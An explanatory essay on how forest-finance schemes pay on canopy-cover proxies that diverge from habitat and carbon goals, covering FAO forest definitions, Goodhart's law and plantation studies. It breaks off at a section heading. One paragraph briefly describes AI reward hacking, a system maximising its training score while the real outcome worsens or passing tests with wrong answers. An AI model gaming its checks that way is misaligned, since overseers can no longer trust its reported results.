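# When measurable ecological proxies diverge from the intent behind environmental funds

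## How an environmental fund turns a purpose into a measurable test

Environmental funds pay governments, communities and landowners to protect or restore nature. Some give grants for planned work, such as patrols or tree nurseries. Others pay only after a result is achieved. *Results-based payment* (Angelsen, Hermansen and colleagues, 2018) defines this arrangement as "a transfer of money conditional upon achieving a predetermined performance target". The result a fund cares about is usually hard to observe. Nobody can count the beetles and measure the soil carbon and clean water across a billion hectares of rainforest every year. So a fund measures something it can observe, such as the share of ground under tree crowns, and bases payment on that.

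A fund's mandate is the written rules under which it may pay, including its stated aims and tests. Its purpose, or intent, is the outcome those rules exist to bring about. A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of an outcome that is hard to measure, and the threshold is the proxy value at which a case passes. The verifier is the person, institution or program that decides whether a case passes. A false acceptance is a case that the verifier passes although it fails the purpose. This can happen even when the verifier applies the rules exactly as written.

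### From purpose to payment

The Government of Brazil's February 2025 concept note, *Tropical Forest Forever Facility (TFFF)*, covers every step from purpose to measurable test. The plan is to raise about $125 billion, invest it in bonds, and pay tropical countries out of the surplus. The purpose is to keep moist tropical forest standing because it provides the rest of the world with carbon storage, biodiversity, water, and a steadier climate.

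None of those things appears in the payment formula. The proxy is tree canopy cover measured by satellite, and land with more than 20% cover counts as eligible forest unless it is a tree plantation. Each country reports its eligible area once a year, using its own monitoring system or an outside one. Much of the verification consists of a third party checking that this system meets the fund's technical standards. The fund pays $4 a hectare, less deductions. For every hectare a country clears, the fund subtracts 100 hectares from the area it pays for, and more once losses pass 0.3% a year. A country with 200 million hectares that clears 500,000 in a year would be paid for 150 million hectares and receive $600 million instead of $800 million.

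These are proposals, and some have already changed. TFFF (2025), an overview of the next concept note, from September 2025, raises the deduction from 25 to 35 hectares for each hectare that fire damages. The fund launched in November 2025, and *Forest Monitoring*, an undated page from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), describes the operations manual as forthcoming.

The procedure for establishing results in forest finance is called measurement, reporting and verification (MRV). It comes from REDD+, the United Nations framework that rewards developing countries for cutting emissions from deforestation. According to the Coalition for Rainforest Nations, a country cannot receive REDD+ finance until its activities have gone through all three steps.

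### Why funds want simple tests

Cost is the obvious reason to use tree cover as the test. Global Forest Review's *Data & Methods* notes that free satellite images allow frequent, cheap monitoring of tree cover over very large areas. *The Tropical Forest Finance Facility* (de Nevers, Lay and colleagues, 2018), a similar earlier proposal, started with forests partly because health and education have no comparable source of data.

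They also wanted one formula for all countries and public data from which anybody could reproduce the allocation. This is fair in a limited but useful sense, because Gabon and Indonesia face the same test and neither has to persuade a committee. A fixed rule also lets a finance ministry that knows its country's forest area and rate of loss estimate next year's payment, as long as the fund's investments perform as expected.

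Angelsen and colleagues report that results-based payment appealed to Norway, a major forest donor, because it seemed low-risk. An ordinary grant can be lost to corruption or incompetence before it achieves anything, whereas results-based funds are paid only after the result is achieved. The Brazilian design also fixes the eligible zone with a scientific map of biomes, the world's large ecological regions, partly so that countries cannot gain by proposing their own boundaries.

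These are all reasons to take judgement away from the verifier. An official with discretion costs money and may favour friends, but could also refuse to count a field of eucalyptus as rainforest.

### What the forest terms mean

Canopy cover is the percentage of the ground under tree crowns, seen from above. UN-REDD's *Canopy Cover*, which takes its wording from the UN climate science panel, specifies a vertical projection of the outermost perimeter of the foliage, so small gaps inside a crown count as covered. The figure does not include the tree's species, its age or what lives beneath it.

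A plantation is an intensively managed planted stand of one or a few tree species, usually of even age. FAO's *Definitions* add regular spacing and exclude stands planted for restoration or protection, and planted forest that resembles natural forest at maturity. FAO still counts plantations as forest, which matters for any fund that uses its thresholds.

Natural forest means forest of native species that has never been cleared or has regrown largely by natural processes. UN-REDD (2021), the UN programme that helps countries take part in REDD+, notes that the term has no official definition under the UN climate convention. Governments write their own definitions, which determine which forests the convention's safeguards protect and where a plantation may replace what is already there.

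Degradation is damage that leaves a forest above the threshold for counting as forest. The United Nations' *Explanatory notes for reporting* (2025) acknowledge that this term also has no internationally accepted definition. The Government of Brazil therefore adds another proxy by counting burned forest as degraded, since satellites can detect burn scars and people start nearly all rainforest fires. This proxy would not detect logging that removes only the big trees.

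### Three sources of divergence

A test and its purpose can come apart through omission, mismeasurement or response, and the remedies differ.

Omission means that the proxy leaves out part of the purpose from the day somebody writes the rule. FAO observed in *Need and Tools for Harmonization* that the main international definitions of forest served quite different purposes: one treated trees as a resource, another dealt with carbon, and a third with biodiversity. Yet all of them use thresholds such as minimum area. A biodiversity fund can adopt a threshold that suits a timber inventory without anyone checking whether it tracks biodiversity.

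Mismeasurement means that the verifier gets the proxy wrong. In a training course, UN-REDD (2021) asks forest officials whether their method can tell felled forest that is waiting to regrow from land that has become a farm, and whether they could see the difference on an optical image. They may well be unable to if both are bare soil that month. Measurement differences can determine whether a country qualifies for a fund. When the Government of Brazil compared satellite datasets for the zone its fund would cover, yearly loss was about 0.63% in Global Forest Watch's data and 0.31% in data from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The fund's entry limit is 0.5%, so a country with the average loss would qualify under the second dataset but not the first.

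*Three days to TFFF launch*, a newsletter article, attributes much of that gap to definitions rather than error. Both systems use images from the same Landsat satellites but define forest differently. The difference hardly matters for many countries, but for Myanmar one system finds three times as much eligible forest as the other. Sharper images would not settle this disagreement, because it is about which proxy to use.

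Response means that recipients change what they do in order to pass the test. Results-based payment invites this by design because recipients are supposed to choose their own methods, and the cheapest may not be the one the fund intended. They can alter the land or the calculation. Angelsen and colleagues call the second gaming, in which self-interest guides unavoidable choices about data without anyone having to fabricate anything. Their example is Brazil's reference level, the past deforestation rate against which the country measures its reductions. For the Amazon Fund, which collects donations for reduced deforestation, Brazil used a ten-year average and updated it every five years, which gave a claim of $21.5 billion for results up to 2016. For the UN climate convention, it kept the starting year at 1996, so the years of heavy clearing stayed in the average and the claim for the same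 forest would have come to $36.4 billion.

A perfectly accurate verifier would remove only measurement error. Real verifiers estimate a plot's canopy cover and pass the plot if the estimate meets the threshold. If the estimate always equaled the true cover, a plot with enough canopy but no wildlife would be certain to pass. Perfect accuracy may even help an owner who wants to do the minimum. When measurements are imprecise, a cautious owner keeps 30% canopy to be sure of meeting a 20% threshold, but with exact measurements the owner needs to keep only 20%.

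### A worked example with 100 plots

Suppose a fund's purpose is to provide habitat for native forest species. It offers $100 a year for each plot with at least 20% canopy cover, and the district has 100 plots. Seventy are natural forest with about 80% canopy and good habitat. Five are eucalyptus plantations with 60% canopy and almost no habitat. The other 25 are pasture with a few scattered trees.

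At first the fund works with poor imagery and mistakes three of the pastures for woodland. It passes 78 plots, and eight of them are false acceptances, namely these three pastures and the five plantations. Better imagery corrects the three errors, but the plantations still pass because they do have 60% canopy.

Now the owners learn the rule. An owner of pasture could restore native forest for $150 a year or plant eucalyptus for $40. Only eucalyptus costs less than the fund's $100 payment, so 20 of the 25 pasture owners plant it. The other five have land too dry for trees. Then a timber buyer arrives who can reach 30 of the natural forest plots by road. The owners of those plots could earn the equivalent of $90 a year by felling everything and losing the fund's payment, or $100 by leaving the forest alone. Thinning the forest to 25% canopy and grazing cattle between the remaining trees would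 earn them $50 on top of the $100, so all 30 owners thin, which destroys the habitat.

| | Plots that pass | With habitat | False acceptances | Fund pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor imagery | 78 | 70 | 8 | $7,800 |
| Exact imagery | 75 | 70 | 5 | $7,500 |
| Exact imagery, after owners respond | 95 | 40 | 55 | $9,500 |

The number of passing plots has risen from 75 to 95, so the programme is a success by the fund's own measure. But habitat has fallen from 70 plots to 40, and 58% of the money goes to false acceptances, even though the verifier has not misread any plots.

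The fund is only partly to blame. The timber buyer would have come anyway, and without any payment the 30 owners would have felled everything for $90 each. The threshold made them keep 25% canopy, but this saved none of the habitat the fund wanted to protect. If the fund had paid the same $100 only for plots with habitat, those owners would have earned more by leaving the forest alone ($100) than by felling it ($90) or thinning it ($50). The fund would have kept all 70 plots for $7,000.

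The numbers are invented, but Project Drawdown's *What to know about the Tropical Forest Forever Facility from COP30* makes the same objection to the Brazilian fund. Tropical forests typically have more than 80% canopy cover, so with a threshold of 20%, a forest can be heavily cleared or degraded and still qualify for payment.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, remarked that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) starts from the popular version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

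*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the law into four mechanisms. In its basic model, which closely fits a forest fund, a regulator cares about a goal *G*, can observe only a metric *M*, and accepts every state of the world in which *M* is at least a threshold *c*.

In the regressional variant, the metric is the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high metric also selects for noise. If a fund can afford only ten plots and picks the ten with the densest canopy, some will have dense canopy because the forest is rich and others because a fast-growing exotic has a closed crown. On average, the ten will hold less habitat than their canopy suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant show that this happens with any inexact metric. This variant may still be the mildest of the four, since a fund that knows roughly how noisy its metric is can adjust for the noise.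 *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as seemingly the easiest to beat.

The extremal variant occurs when selection pushes a proxy beyond the range in which anyone observed its relationship to the goal. In a survey of natural forests, those with denser canopies might well have more species. But a block of conifers planted very close together can have a denser canopy than any forest in the survey and hardly any plants beneath it. This failure is harder to foresee because the relationship looks sound until it fails.

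The causal variant arises when the regulator acts on the metric directly. Centuries of growth give old forest both a closed canopy and rich wildlife. A fund that plants trees on bare ground produces the canopy without the centuries of growth that rich wildlife depends on.

The adversarial variant involves other people with their own aims, like the owners in the second round above. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect" in this variant. The name comes from a possibly apocryphal story in which the British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. A forest version would be an owner who clears native woodland to collect a grant for replanting it.

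The harm from maximizing a metric depends on how far the metric can diverge from the goal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* analyzes the simple case in which the metric equals the goal plus a discrepancy. If the discrepancy follows a normal distribution, pushing the metric up brings only a weak form of Goodhart's law. If very large discrepancies are common enough, and more common than very large values of the goal, a higher score goes with a worse outcome among the highest scorers. The result does not apply literally to canopy cover, which cannot exceed 100%. It is a better warning for quantities with no ceiling, such as hectares planted or tonnes of carbon claimed.

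Manheim and Garrabrant argue that all these effects matter more when more power goes into optimising the proxy, so they consider them especially critical for AI. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) defines reward hacking as an AI system finding a way of acting that maximises its training score while the outcome that the score stood for gets worse. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a test bed for studying reward hacking, counts a case whenever a program passes its automatic test but the answer is wrong. This is a false acceptance in the sense used for forest plots.

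## The international definition of forest and why it counts plantations

Most governments report their forests to FAO under a definition that grew out of surveys of the world's timber. A eucalyptus plantation and a rainforest both meet it. That does little harm in a survey of wood supplies, but governments now use the same definition for climate pledges and development goals, where the difference between the two matters a great deal.

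### From a timber survey to a 10% threshold

FAO began work in October 1945, when governments feared a shortage of timber for rebuilding after the war. *Earlier global assessments*, FAO's history of its surveys, describes the first one, published in 1948. FAO sent a questionnaire to every country, and the 101 that replied held about two-thirds of the world's forests. FAO asked mainly about the area of forest, how much of it was productive, how easily loggers could reach the wood, how fast the trees grew and how much people felled. The total forest area came to 4.0 billion hectares. The compilers were not sure what all the answers meant, because foresters had no commonly accepted definitions for some of their more important terms.

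The same problem affected the later surveys. FAO compared its 1963 figures with those from 1958 and concluded that, for some countries, the large differences came more from better knowledge or stricter use of definitions than from any change in the forests.

FAO first put numbers into the definition in its 1980 assessment, which covered 76 tropical countries. Forest had to have at least 10% canopy cover, trees at least 7 metres tall and an area of at least 10 hectares. These figures gave FAO a common standard to which it could adjust each country's data. From 1988, FAO's reports set the minimum canopy cover at 20% for industrialised countries and 10% for developing ones, so an open woodland with 15% cover was forest in Kenya but not in Spain. FAO first applied a single 10% minimum everywhere in its 2000 assessment.

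| FAO assessment | Minimum canopy cover | Reported forest area (billion hectares) |
|---|---|---|
| 1948 | No figure | 4.0 |
| 1963 | No figure | 3.8 |
| 1980 | 10% | 2.1 (tropical developing countries only) |
| 1990 | 20% industrialised, 10% developing | 3.4 |
| 1995 | 20% industrialised, 10% developing | 3.4 |
| 2000 | 10% | 3.9 |
| 2025 | 10% | 4.1 |

The world lost a net 9.4 million hectares of forest a year during the 1990s, yet the reported total for 2000 was about 500 million hectares higher than the total for 1995. The new thresholds alone added about 300 million hectares, including 118 million in Australia, where trees often stand far apart.

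FAO avoided this mistake in its own trend figures by recalculating the 1990 areas of temperate and boreal forest under the new definition. It still warns against comparing data from different assessments, because countries also revise their old figures when better ones become available. A fund that took its baseline from one assessment and its result from the next could easily pay for an increase in forest that came only from a changed definition or revised data.

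### What counts as forest today

FAO's *Terms and definitions used in FRA 2010* gives the definition that is still in use. Land is forest if it meets all of these conditions:

- It covers more than 0.5 hectares.
- Its trees are higher than 5 metres, or able to grow that high on the site.
- Its canopy cover is more than 10%, or the trees are able to reach that figure on the site.
- People do not use it mainly for farming or as urban land.

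The area, height and canopy conditions describe vegetation, which a surveyor or a satellite can measure. The condition about use depends on what the land is intended for, and it often decides whether land counts as forest. Keenan, Reams and colleagues (2015), in *Dynamics of global forest area*, call the definition essentially one of land use, because it includes land that temporarily has no trees but is still intended for forestry or conservation.

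A clear-cut hillside can still count as forest. Carle and Holmgren's *Definitions Related to Planted Forests* sets out the rules for the 2000 assessment, under which felling is deforestation only if the land goes to another use or the canopy stays below 10% for the long term. Land that is replanted within ten years remains forest throughout. A field of newly planted pine seedlings is also forest, because the trees can reach 5 metres. A satellite image doesn't show what the owner plans to do or how tall the seedlings will grow, so a verifier who works only from images is not really applying FAO's definition.

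FAO left rubber, oil palm and coconut plantations out of its 1980 and 1990 assessments. In 2000 it began to count rubber and cork oak as forest, but it still treated oil palm and coconut as farm crops. World Rainforest Movement's *Nagoya* (2010), an article by an organisation that campaigns against industrial plantations, quotes FAO as explaining that rubber trees had become a significant source of fibre for the wood industry. It also points out that the oil palm is native to tropical Africa, while rubber was introduced there. Under FAO's classification, replacing rubber with oil palm counts as deforestation, but replacing rainforest with rubber does not.

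Many trees also fall outside the definition. Coffee growing under tall native trees counts as farmland however dense the canopy, and a grove of 0.4 hectares is too small to count as forest. More than 43% of the world's farmland has over 10% tree cover, and none of it counts as forest. A fund that used the definition unchanged would accept a stand of Christmas trees and reject some land that birds and insects use.

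The 10% minimum also permits heavy thinning. A hectare of forest with 80% canopy cover might have 160 trees, with crowns of 50 square metres that do not overlap. If loggers felled 139 of them, the other 21 would still cover 10.5% of the ground. According to a calculation for Tanzania, forests there could lose 88% of their trees and up to 87% of their carbon without being classified as deforested.

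Even the simple percentages are hard to apply consistently. FAO has a separate category, "other wooded land", for land with 5–10% canopy cover and some shrubland. Keenan and colleagues found that the world total for this category rose from 974 million hectares in 2010 to 1,204 million in 2015. Almost all of the increase came from Australia newly reporting an area of other wooded land twice the size of its forests.

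### The Kyoto Protocol let countries choose

Governments needed a definition of forest to account for planting and clearing under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that limited industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions. In 2001 the treaty's members agreed that each country could set its own minimum area between 0.05 and 1 hectare, minimum canopy cover between 10% and 30%, and minimum tree height between 2 and 5 metres. As in FAO's definition, young stands, temporarily bare land and plantations all counted as forest.

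This flexibility is sensible because trees in a dry country grow shorter and further apart than trees in Borneo, and because it let governments that already had a forest inventory keep their own thresholds. But the choice of threshold also affected how much a country could earn from the protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, under which industrialised countries could buy emission credits from projects in developing countries. Forestry projects qualified only if they planted trees on land that was not already forest, so a higher canopy threshold gave a country more land on which it could earn credits. Uganda, Ghana, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Thailand, India and Peru all raised their canopy thresholds.

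If a country raises its canopy cover threshold from 10% to 30%, a natural woodland with 20% cover no longer counts as forest, even though its trees haven't changed. A project might then qualify for credits by turning the woodland into a plantation. The rules required that reforested land had been without forest at the end of 1989, but they applied the country's own definition of forest to that date, so the woodland would have passed.

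Most of these projects did not go ahead, mainly for financial and administrative reasons, so the direct damage was probably small. But the reclassified woodland lost its status as forest, which made it easier to convert to other uses.

The episode also shows why no single threshold would solve the problem. If the minimum canopy cover is 10%, loggers can remove most of a dense forest's canopy before it stops counting as forest. A minimum of 30% makes some of that thinning count as deforestation, but it excludes open woodland, which may then have no protection. A country with both rainforest and savanna woodland needs at least two thresholds, or a test of something other than canopy.

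### FAO's reasons for counting plantations

FAO's main argument for its definition is that it makes forest data comparable. When Mongabay, an environmental news site, asked about the definition in 2017, FAO forestry official Anssi Pekkarinen replied that a broad definition allows consistent reporting and suits most countries because it covers many types of forest. FAO had consulted governments at length before adopting it, and many of them had built it into their own data collection, so FAO had no plan to change it.

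FAO has described its global definitions as "in a sense compromises" and argued that even minor changes increase the risk of inconsistent reporting over time. The 300 million hectares that appeared in 2000 are good evidence of that risk. If FAO dropped plantations from the total, it would have to recalculate every country's figures back to 1990 or publish another jump that did not reflect a real change in forests.

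The older reason for counting plantations as forest is timber planning, and it is still partly valid. Carle and Holmgren, who both worked for FAO, report that industrial plantations made up 3% of the world's forest area in 2000. These plantations supplied an estimated 22% to 35% of the wood that industry used that year. A ministry that left them out would badly misjudge its future wood supply. This is a strong reason to count plantations, but it does not show that they belong in the same total as rainforest.

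The best argument for counting all forest in a single total may be that nobody has found a good way to divide it. Carle and Holmgren write that the difference between semi-natural and planted forest is essentially arbitrary. Foresters have tried to define that difference since at least 1967, when a symposium in Canberra debated what to call a stand of introduced trees that had begun to reseed itself. Participants generally agreed that the stand was man-made for the first 250 years and naturalised after that.

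Governments had considerable discretion over what to count as a plantation in the 2000 assessment, and neighbouring countries with apparently similar forestry reached opposite conclusions. Ireland reported that 100% of its forest was plantation, Denmark 92% and the United Kingdom 57%. Germany, Austria and Finland reported none, presumably because they classed their planted stands of native trees as semi-natural. Sweden reported 572,000 hectares of plantation, of which 550,000 were a single North American pine species.

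But this difficulty is much greater in Europe than in the tropics. Carle and Holmgren say the line is clearer where people plant a single species in regular rows, manage it intensively and fell it after a short time, as they often do in tropical and subtropical countries. So a tropical forest fund has a rather weak excuse for not trying to draw the line.

FAO's last defence is that it reports planted forest separately, so readers can look up how much of the total is planted. Its 2000 assessment classed 5% of the world's forest as plantations and the rest as natural forest, and every assessment since has included some version of this division.

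### The critics' objections

In 2017 nearly 200 organisations signed an open letter from the World Rainforest Movement asking FAO to stop classing industrial plantations as forest. According to Mongabay, the letter objected partly to the word "forest". People think of forests as good, so a pulp company that says it is "planting forests" benefits from the reputation of natural forests. An extra column for plantations in a statistical table does not answer this complaint, because hardly anyone who reads the company's advertising will see the table.

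The more serious objection is that a country can lose natural forest without a change in its forest area. World Rainforest Movement cites FAO's 2010 report, which states that when people cut down part of a forest and replant it, "there is no change in forest area". On the Chinese island of Hainan, natural forest shrank by 22% between 1988 and 2005 while rubber and pulp plantations grew by more than 400%, and total forest cover stayed the same.

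William Laurance, an ecologist at James Cook University in Australia, told Mongabay that the definition lets countries mask such losses and that this was already happening in India and China. Pekkarinen did not defend the practice. FAO holds that countries must avoid clearing natural forest for plantations, even though its headline figure would not show such clearing.

Sasaki and Putz (2009) warned in *Critical need for new definitions of "forest" and "forest degradation" in global climate change agreements* that climate agreements using the Kyoto ranges would allow severe carbon loss in places that technically remained forest. They recommended separating natural forest from plantations and raising the minimum canopy cover to 40%. Under the higher minimum, loggers in the one-hectare example above could fell only about half the trees before the land stopped counting as forest. The change would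 also exclude a good deal of dry woodland, for the same reason Kyoto's 30% option did.

In principle, a measure of degradation could detect the thinning without a change to the threshold. FAO's 2000 rules defined degradation as a reduction of canopy cover or stocking within a forest. But the term still has no agreed international definition. In 2025, an FAO task force was working on one.

Not all critics blame FAO. Robin Chazdon, an ecologist who studies how tropical forests regrow, told Mongabay that combining natural forests and plantations gives very misleading information. Chazdon still wanted plantations counted, but separately, and thought countries were exploiting a vague definition to show whatever they liked, which was "not really FAO's fault". This seems fair, since FAO wrote the definition to take an inventory, not to measure success.

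### Whether separate reporting is enough

Keenan and colleagues analysed FAO's 2015 assessment and found that the world's forest area had fallen by 3% since 1990, from 4,128 million hectares to 3,999 million. Natural forest had fallen by 6%, from 3,961 million hectares to 3,721 million. Planted forest had grown from 168 million hectares to 278 million, which offset nearly half of the net loss of natural forest in the total.

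The gap remains in the latest assessment, which UN-REDD's *Global deforestation slows, but forests remain under pressure, FAO report shows* (2025) summarises. Forest covers 4.14 billion hectares, or 32% of the world's land. Of this, 3.83 billion hectares are naturally regenerating and 312 million are planted. The naturally regenerating area has shrunk by 324 million hectares since 1990.

Between 2015 and 2025 the world lost a net 4.12 million hectares of forest a year. Daily Sabah's *Türkiye ranks among top nations increasing forest coverage* gives FAO's figure for naturally regenerating forest alone as 6.97 million hectares a year, so the total captures only about three-fifths of that loss. New planting accounts for the difference of 2.85 million hectares a year. Some of it was on farmland or grassland, and "planted" is a broader term than "plantation", so the difference does not measure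 how much natural forest people turned into plantations.

Reporting natural and planted forest separately works for anyone who uses the separate figures, but the United Nations has not always done so. Indicator 15.1.1 of its Sustainable Development Goals, which run from 2016 to 2030, is forest area as a share of land area, and FAO calculates it from each country's total forest area, including plantations. If a country with 10 million hectares of natural forest replaces 1 million of them with eucalyptus plantations, FAO's detailed tables will record the loss of a tenth of the natural forest, but indicator 15.1.1 will not change.

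A second indicator, 15.2.1, has five parts, none of which measures natural forest directly: the rate of change in forest area, the quantity of living wood above ground, the share of forest in protected areas, the share with a long-term management plan, and the area that independent bodies have certified as well managed. The quantity of living wood would probably fall after the switch to eucalyptus, at least while the trees were young. But the share of forest with a management plan might well rise, since a pulp company is likely to have one.

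A fund meant to support living ecosystems would clearly do better to use the area of natural forest instead of total forest area. However, it would then rely much more on a figure that governments supply themselves. A country now gains little by classifying a planted stand as semi-natural, but it would have a reason to do so if it were paid for each hectare of natural forest. The European figures from 2000 suggest that the definitions leave considerable scope for such reclassification.

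Some of the reported figures are also extrapolated rather than measured. Keenan and colleagues note that, for the 2015 assessment, national officials estimated every 2015 figure by extrapolating from earlier data, generally in a straight line. That may be good enough for a global overview, but a fund that used such figures would pay as if the earlier trend had continued, whether or not it had.

The net figure for naturally regenerating forest has a smaller version of the same problem, because scrub growing back on an abandoned farm partly offsets the felling of old forest elsewhere. UN-REDD separately reports at least 1.18 billion hectares of primary forest, which people have not visibly disturbed. A fund meant to protect old forest would need that figure as well.

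### What countries have pledged under the Bonn Challenge

The Bonn Challenge is probably the clearest case of a pledge that uses only a total area. The German government and the International Union for Conservation of Nature launched it in 2011. Governments pledge hectares toward its current goal of bringing 350 million hectares of degraded land under restoration by 2030.

Lewis, Wheeler and Mitchard (2019), in *Restoring natural forests is the best way to remove atmospheric carbon*, examined what countries planned to grow under this and similar schemes. Forty-three countries had pledged nearly 300 million hectares, and 24 of them had published detailed plans covering two-thirds of that area. Commercial tree plantations made up 45% of the planned area, agroforestry (growing trees and crops together) 21%, and natural forest that would regrow largely by itself only 34%.

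Lewis and colleagues partly blame FAO's definition of forest. A plantation normally counts as forest, so planting one on degraded land is technically forest restoration. They want a definition of restoration that excludes monocultures. This would help, but I doubt that changing FAO's definition alone would be enough for the Bonn Challenge.

FAO classifies land where crops grow under trees as farmland, but governments still count agroforestry towards their pledges. A pledge would therefore need a separate target for natural forest, however FAO defined forest.

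The mix of natural forest and plantations matters greatly for carbon storage, one of the main reasons for the pledges. Lewis and colleagues estimated that the full 350 million hectares would store 42 billion tonnes of carbon by 2100 if it were all natural forest, 16 billion under the planned mix, and 1.1 billion if it were all plantations. Plantations store so little because companies fell them every 10 to 20 years and turn most of the wood into paper and chipboard, which soon decompose. Longer rotations or more durable products would narrow the gap but would probably reduce profits.

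The estimate for natural forest depends on nobody clearing it again before 2100. If governments followed the planned mix but cleared the regrown forest for bioenergy crops after 2050, the total would drop from 16 billion tonnes to 3 billion.

That assumption looks optimistic. *The pan-tropical age distribution of regenerating tropical moist forest* (Bousfield and Edwards, 2025) used satellite data for 1990 to 2023 to map 51 million hectares of regrowing moist forest, of which 52% was five years old or younger and only 6% had reached 20 years. Much of the young forest is probably part of a cycle in which farmers abandon land, let it regrow and clear it again. The paper also puts natural regeneration at 34% of tropical restoration pledges, or 64 million hectares, but it takes that share from Lewis and colleagues, so it does not independently confirm their figure.

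Payments can make this worse. Bousfield and Edwards report that in Costa Rica, payments for environmental services make it more profitable to replace regrowing natural forest with plantations of native trees, which have less environmental value. Young regrowth receives little carbon finance, because the rules require land to have been consistently forested or unforested for ten years. Bousfield and Edwards say the greatest uncertainty in their map comes from the difficulty of telling regrowth from plantations. They are more confident about forest over 20 years old, since growers in much of the tropics cut down eucalyptus and acacia before the trees are ten.

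## What canopy cover reveals about biodiversity and what it misses

Bousfield and Edwards had trouble telling regrowing forest from plantations on their satellite map. How much that matters depends on how different the two are on the ground. Ecologists have counted birds, bees, beetles, mammals and trees in many kinds of wooded land that a fund measuring only canopy cover would treat as the same, and they often found large differences. These can come from the choice of trees, the age and height of the forest, hunting, or planting trees where forest never grew.

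### Which trees make up the canopy

China's Grain for Green programme, the world's largest reforestation scheme, has paid rural households since 1999 to turn sloping cropland and scrub into forest, shrubland or grass, mainly to control soil erosion. Hua, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Opportunities for biodiversity gains under the world's largest reforestation programme*, report that by 2013 the government had spent $46.9 billion and re-established 27.8 million hectares of forest. They searched 258 publications for what people had planted. Of 202 locations, most of them counties, 166 had monocultures, 78 had mixed plantings of two to five tree species, and only three were reported to have any native forest.

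The team then compared wildlife in part of Sichuan province where households had mostly planted eucalyptus, bamboo, Japanese cedar or small mixtures. They made more than 1,100 bird counts over two seasons and trapped bees in 74 plots, covering the planted forests, cropland and native forest. Every planted stand they surveyed had a closed canopy, so all would have passed a canopy test.

| Comparison | Bird species | Bee species |
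|---|---|---|
| Mixed planting against cropland | 25–41% more in winter, about the same in the breeding season | 87–92% fewer |
| Monocultures against cropland | About the same or fewer | About the same under eucalyptus, 87–92% fewer under bamboo and cedar |
| All planted forest against native forest | Usually 17–61% fewer | Usually 49–91% fewer |

Canopy cover was a misleading guide to bee diversity. Most of the planted forests had far fewer bee species than open fields, probably because bees depend on flowers and few plants flower under dense cedar. Cropland also had more bee species found in no other habitat in the study than the planted forests did.

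The comparison with cropland is imperfect because the programme had left so little sloping cropland that the team had to survey flatter fields, which might hold more or fewer species. People had also logged the native forest for a long time, so the gap between planted forest and undisturbed forest is probably wider than the table shows.

Hua and colleagues interviewed 166 households and found that mixed plantings earned about as much as monocultures, so switching to them would bring more birds with almost no loss of income. If native forest earned nothing, a household that switched to it would lose an average of $431 per hectare a year, or about 13% of its income.

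Biodiversity was only a secondary aim of Grain for Green, so it would be unfair to call the programme a failure because of its results for bees. But plantations also do poorly on erosion control compared with native forest. *The biodiversity and ecosystem service contributions and trade-offs of forest restoration approaches* (Hua, Bruijnzeel et al., 2022) combined 264 studies from 53 countries, each of which measured a plantation and a matching native forest in the same area. For each pair of measurements, the paper reports the natural logarithm of the ratio of the plantation's value to the native forest's, so a negative number means the plantation did worse. For example, if a bird species had 7 individuals per hectare in the plantation and 10 in the native forest, the result was ln(0.7), or about −0.36.

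On average, species were 29% less abundant in plantations than in uncleared native forest (95% confidence interval 22% to 36%). Erosion control was 61% worse, though with a much wider interval of 16% to 81%. A eucalyptus stand might still hold soil better than the ploughed slope it replaced, but these comparisons did not test that. Results varied widely between studies, so the 29% average is a poor guide to any particular plantation.

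The same paper compared plantations with restored native forest of similar age. Species were 32% less abundant in the plantations, but there was no clear difference in biomass, the weight of living vegetation above ground. So a fund that measured biomass instead of canopy cover could still mistake a plantation for a recovering forest. Abandoned plantations seem to account for much of that similarity.

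Beetles show a similar pattern. *Limited value of tree plantations for biodiversity conservation*, from the German biodiversity research centre iDiv, describes an analysis of 83 beetle studies. Plantations had significantly fewer beetle species than old-growth forest. Mixed plantations did better than monocultures, and native trees did better than exotic ones.

A dense planted canopy may even hold back recovery. In *Stand structure and plant diversity characteristics of typical artificial forests*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) surveyed former plantations in Hainan, China, that managers had left alone for 20 years. The planted rubber trees still covered 75% of the ground, eucalyptus 50% and acacia 40%. The acacia stands had the most wild trees growing among the planted ones, about 3,500 per hectare. The rubber stands had 1,800, and these wild trees were the thinnest and shortest in the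 survey. Across the plantations, higher planted cover went with lower diversity in the tree layer.

This is suggestive at best, because the survey had only three 20-by-20-metre plots per forest type. Eucalyptus also had just 1,100 wild trees per hectare despite less planted cover than rubber, so shade cannot be the whole explanation.

### Canada's stable forest cover and declining birds

A forest's composition can change even if no one plants exotic species. Betts, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Forest degradation drives widespread avian habitat and population declines*, studied 130,000 square kilometres of eastern Canada from 1985 to 2020. Forest cover rose by a net 6.5%, but old forest shrank by 39%. Loggers had clear-cut more than 3 million hectares. Most of that land now has plantations, thinned conifers or young stands of fast-colonising trees, a change that FAO would not class as deforestation.

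Nobody had mapped bird habitat in 1985, so the team reconstructed it. They took bird counts from 12,272 places between 2006 and 2010 and built a statistical model for each of 54 common forest species. Each model predicted where its species lived from the reflected light recorded in Landsat satellite images. The team then ran the models on images from every year back to 1985.

Habitat shrank for 66% of the species. Among birds of old forest, the golden-crowned kinglet lost 38% of its habitat and the Blackburnian warbler lost 33%. Permanent deforestation caused less than 2% of the total habitat loss.

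The models were only moderately accurate, averaging 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. But the amount of habitat they predicted around 90 roadside routes in the region matched independent bird counts for all but three species. Trained observers make these counts every year along the same routes.

Logging does not explain every decline. Blackburnian warbler numbers fell by about 70%, roughly twice the loss of their habitat, and some birds of young forest declined even though their habitat grew. Betts and colleagues suggest that possible causes include climate change and conditions on the birds' wintering grounds.

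The Canadian study is also encouraging for funds that rely on satellites. Most canopy maps come from the same Landsat images that the bird models used, but reducing those images to a canopy percentage discards information about tree species and age. Betts and colleagues recovered some of that information by fitting the images to bird records, although this works only where people have counted the birds.

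### Lower forests with closed canopies

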